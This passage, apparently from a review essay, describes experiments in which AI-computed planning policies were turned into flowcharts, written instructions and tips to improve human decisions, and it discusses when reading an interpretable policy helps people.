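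The researchers treated looking as a separate decision problem. The state is what the player has seen so far, and the actions are to look at another place or to stop looking and climb. The problem has more than 16 million states. One program computed the best policy, and a second, called AI-Interpret, searched for a simple rule that matched as many of that policy's choices as possible while still scoring well. The researchers then translated the rule into a flowchart.

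In one version of the game, the amounts are small near the ground and large at the top, where each place hides −48, −24, 24 or 48 with equal probability. The flowchart tells the player to look only at the top, and to stop after finding a 48. There are six places at the top. The player makes each further click only if all the earlier ones missed, so the expected number of clicks is

$$1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots + 0.75^5 \approx 3.3$$

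A player who follows this rule spends about $3.30 and finds a 48 about 82 percent of the time. The rule earns 98 percent as much as the best policy.

The researchers tested three versions of the game with different groups of people. The table gives the median score as a share of what the best policy earns.

| Where the large amounts are | People | No flowchart | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | 157 | 83% | 92% |
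| Near the ground | 146 | 76% | 81% |
| Spread evenly | 119 | 43% | 67% |

The first and last differences were significant, but the middle one was not. People tend to look at the nearest rewards first, which is already a good strategy when the large amounts are near the ground, so they had less to learn from the flowchart. The last version had the most complicated flowchart and the largest improvement. Even following that chart perfectly would earn only 75 percent as much as the best policy, because the chart had to be simple enough to use.

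These comparisons are flawed because the researchers told people with flowcharts to follow them and paid them for doing so, but paid the others for points. The results show that people can carry out the strategy and that it works, but not that they would choose to follow it.

In a fourth experiment, with 440 people, the median score was 20.1 points for players with a flowchart and 14.3 for players who were trained with feedback after each round on whether their first move had been the best one. But this training was a weak comparison, because the feedback never covered which places players should have looked at.

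### From flowcharts to instructions

The flowcharts were tedious to use. Each one covered only whether to look at one place, so players had to pick a place, go through the questions, and start again with another if the answer was no. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) compared the most complicated flowchart with written instructions for the same strategy, which listed which places to click first, when to stop and what to click next. To test only whether people could follow the strategy, the researchers marked the places with colors and didn't mention any rewards.

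The 21 people with instructions clicked correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the 21 people with the flowchart (p = 0.018). They also took 21 seconds per round instead of 32.

This seems to be the opposite of the driving study, in which people predicted a car's behavior better from a drawing of its tree than from text. The reason is probably that a readable policy is easier to use when its form matches the decision the reader has to make. Participants in the driving study had to predict the car's next action, and they could follow the tree directly from the traffic to that action. Players could use the flowchart only to check whether to make a click they had already thought of.

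Becker and colleagues then wrote a program that turns such rules into instructions. It looks at the order in which the computed policy does things and adds words such as "until" and "next". For the version with large amounts at the top, the result has the form

$$\text{look at an unseen place at the top}\ \ \mathbf{until}\ \ (\text{all are seen, or the last one held the maximum})$$

The researchers could apply the same rule to other problems by changing a dictionary of terms. One was a road trip that ends at an airport. Ordinary hotels cost between $30 and $45 a night and most airport hotels between $260 and $380, but one airport hotel costs $20. Looking up a price costs $10. Checking ordinary hotels therefore saves at most $15 a night, while finding the cheap airport hotel saves at least $240. In the other, people chose a mortgage, and the interest rates in the later decades mattered most.

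This time people could ignore the instructions. Among the 109 people analyzed, those with instructions still did significantly better in both tasks than those without. This is better evidence than the flowchart experiments provided that people will use a readable strategy voluntarily.

A single piece of advice may sometimes be enough to improve people's decisions. Osbert Bastani, who had worked on the tree-copying method VIPER, later co-wrote *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), which describes an algorithm that extracts good practices from records of decisions and presents them as short tips. The tips significantly improved people's performance in a task that required a series of decisions. People combined the tips with their own experience and discovered strategies that the tips hadn't mentioned.

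### When reading is worth the effort

Reading a policy takes attention, and it helps only if the reader learns something new that they can act on. In the Minecraft experiment, the experts already worked well with a helpful robot, so the decision trees mostly distracted them. In the monkey game, people whose intuition was already good gained little from a flowchart, while those facing the least intuitive version gained a lot. In Overcooked, people who saw a weak policy but couldn't change it gained little from reading it, while people who could edit the policy were able to act on what they read, and each improvement lasted for the rest of the game.

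Advice is a harder case, because the doctor already knows from the recommendation what the policy would do. Reading the reasons can improve the decision only by helping the doctor judge which recommendations to refuse. The doctor therefore has to look at the reasons and be able to tell good ones from bad ones. The doctors in the simulated ward could apparently recognize a dangerous dose without the reasons.

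This would explain why readability seems to help people learning a strategy more than people taking advice. But the doctors' studies compared advice with and without an explanation, while the lessons compared a readable strategy with no help. If Nagendran and colleagues had compared only explained advice with no advice, they would have found a large effect on prescriptions too, and might have credited the explanation.

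People can also learn from a policy without reading it. Becker and colleagues describe a tutor that Callaway and colleagues built for the monkey game. It used a computed policy to respond to every click, praising good clicks and making players wait after bad ones. Players got better at planning, and the improvement carried over to a different version of the game.

A fairer test of flowcharts would include a group of players for whom a program highlights the next place to look. This group would probably do at least as well as the flowchart group while it had the help, since people with flowcharts often failed to follow them correctly. The researchers could then take away both kinds of help and change the rewards slightly. If readability helps people learn, the flowchart group should adapt better than the group that only followed highlights.
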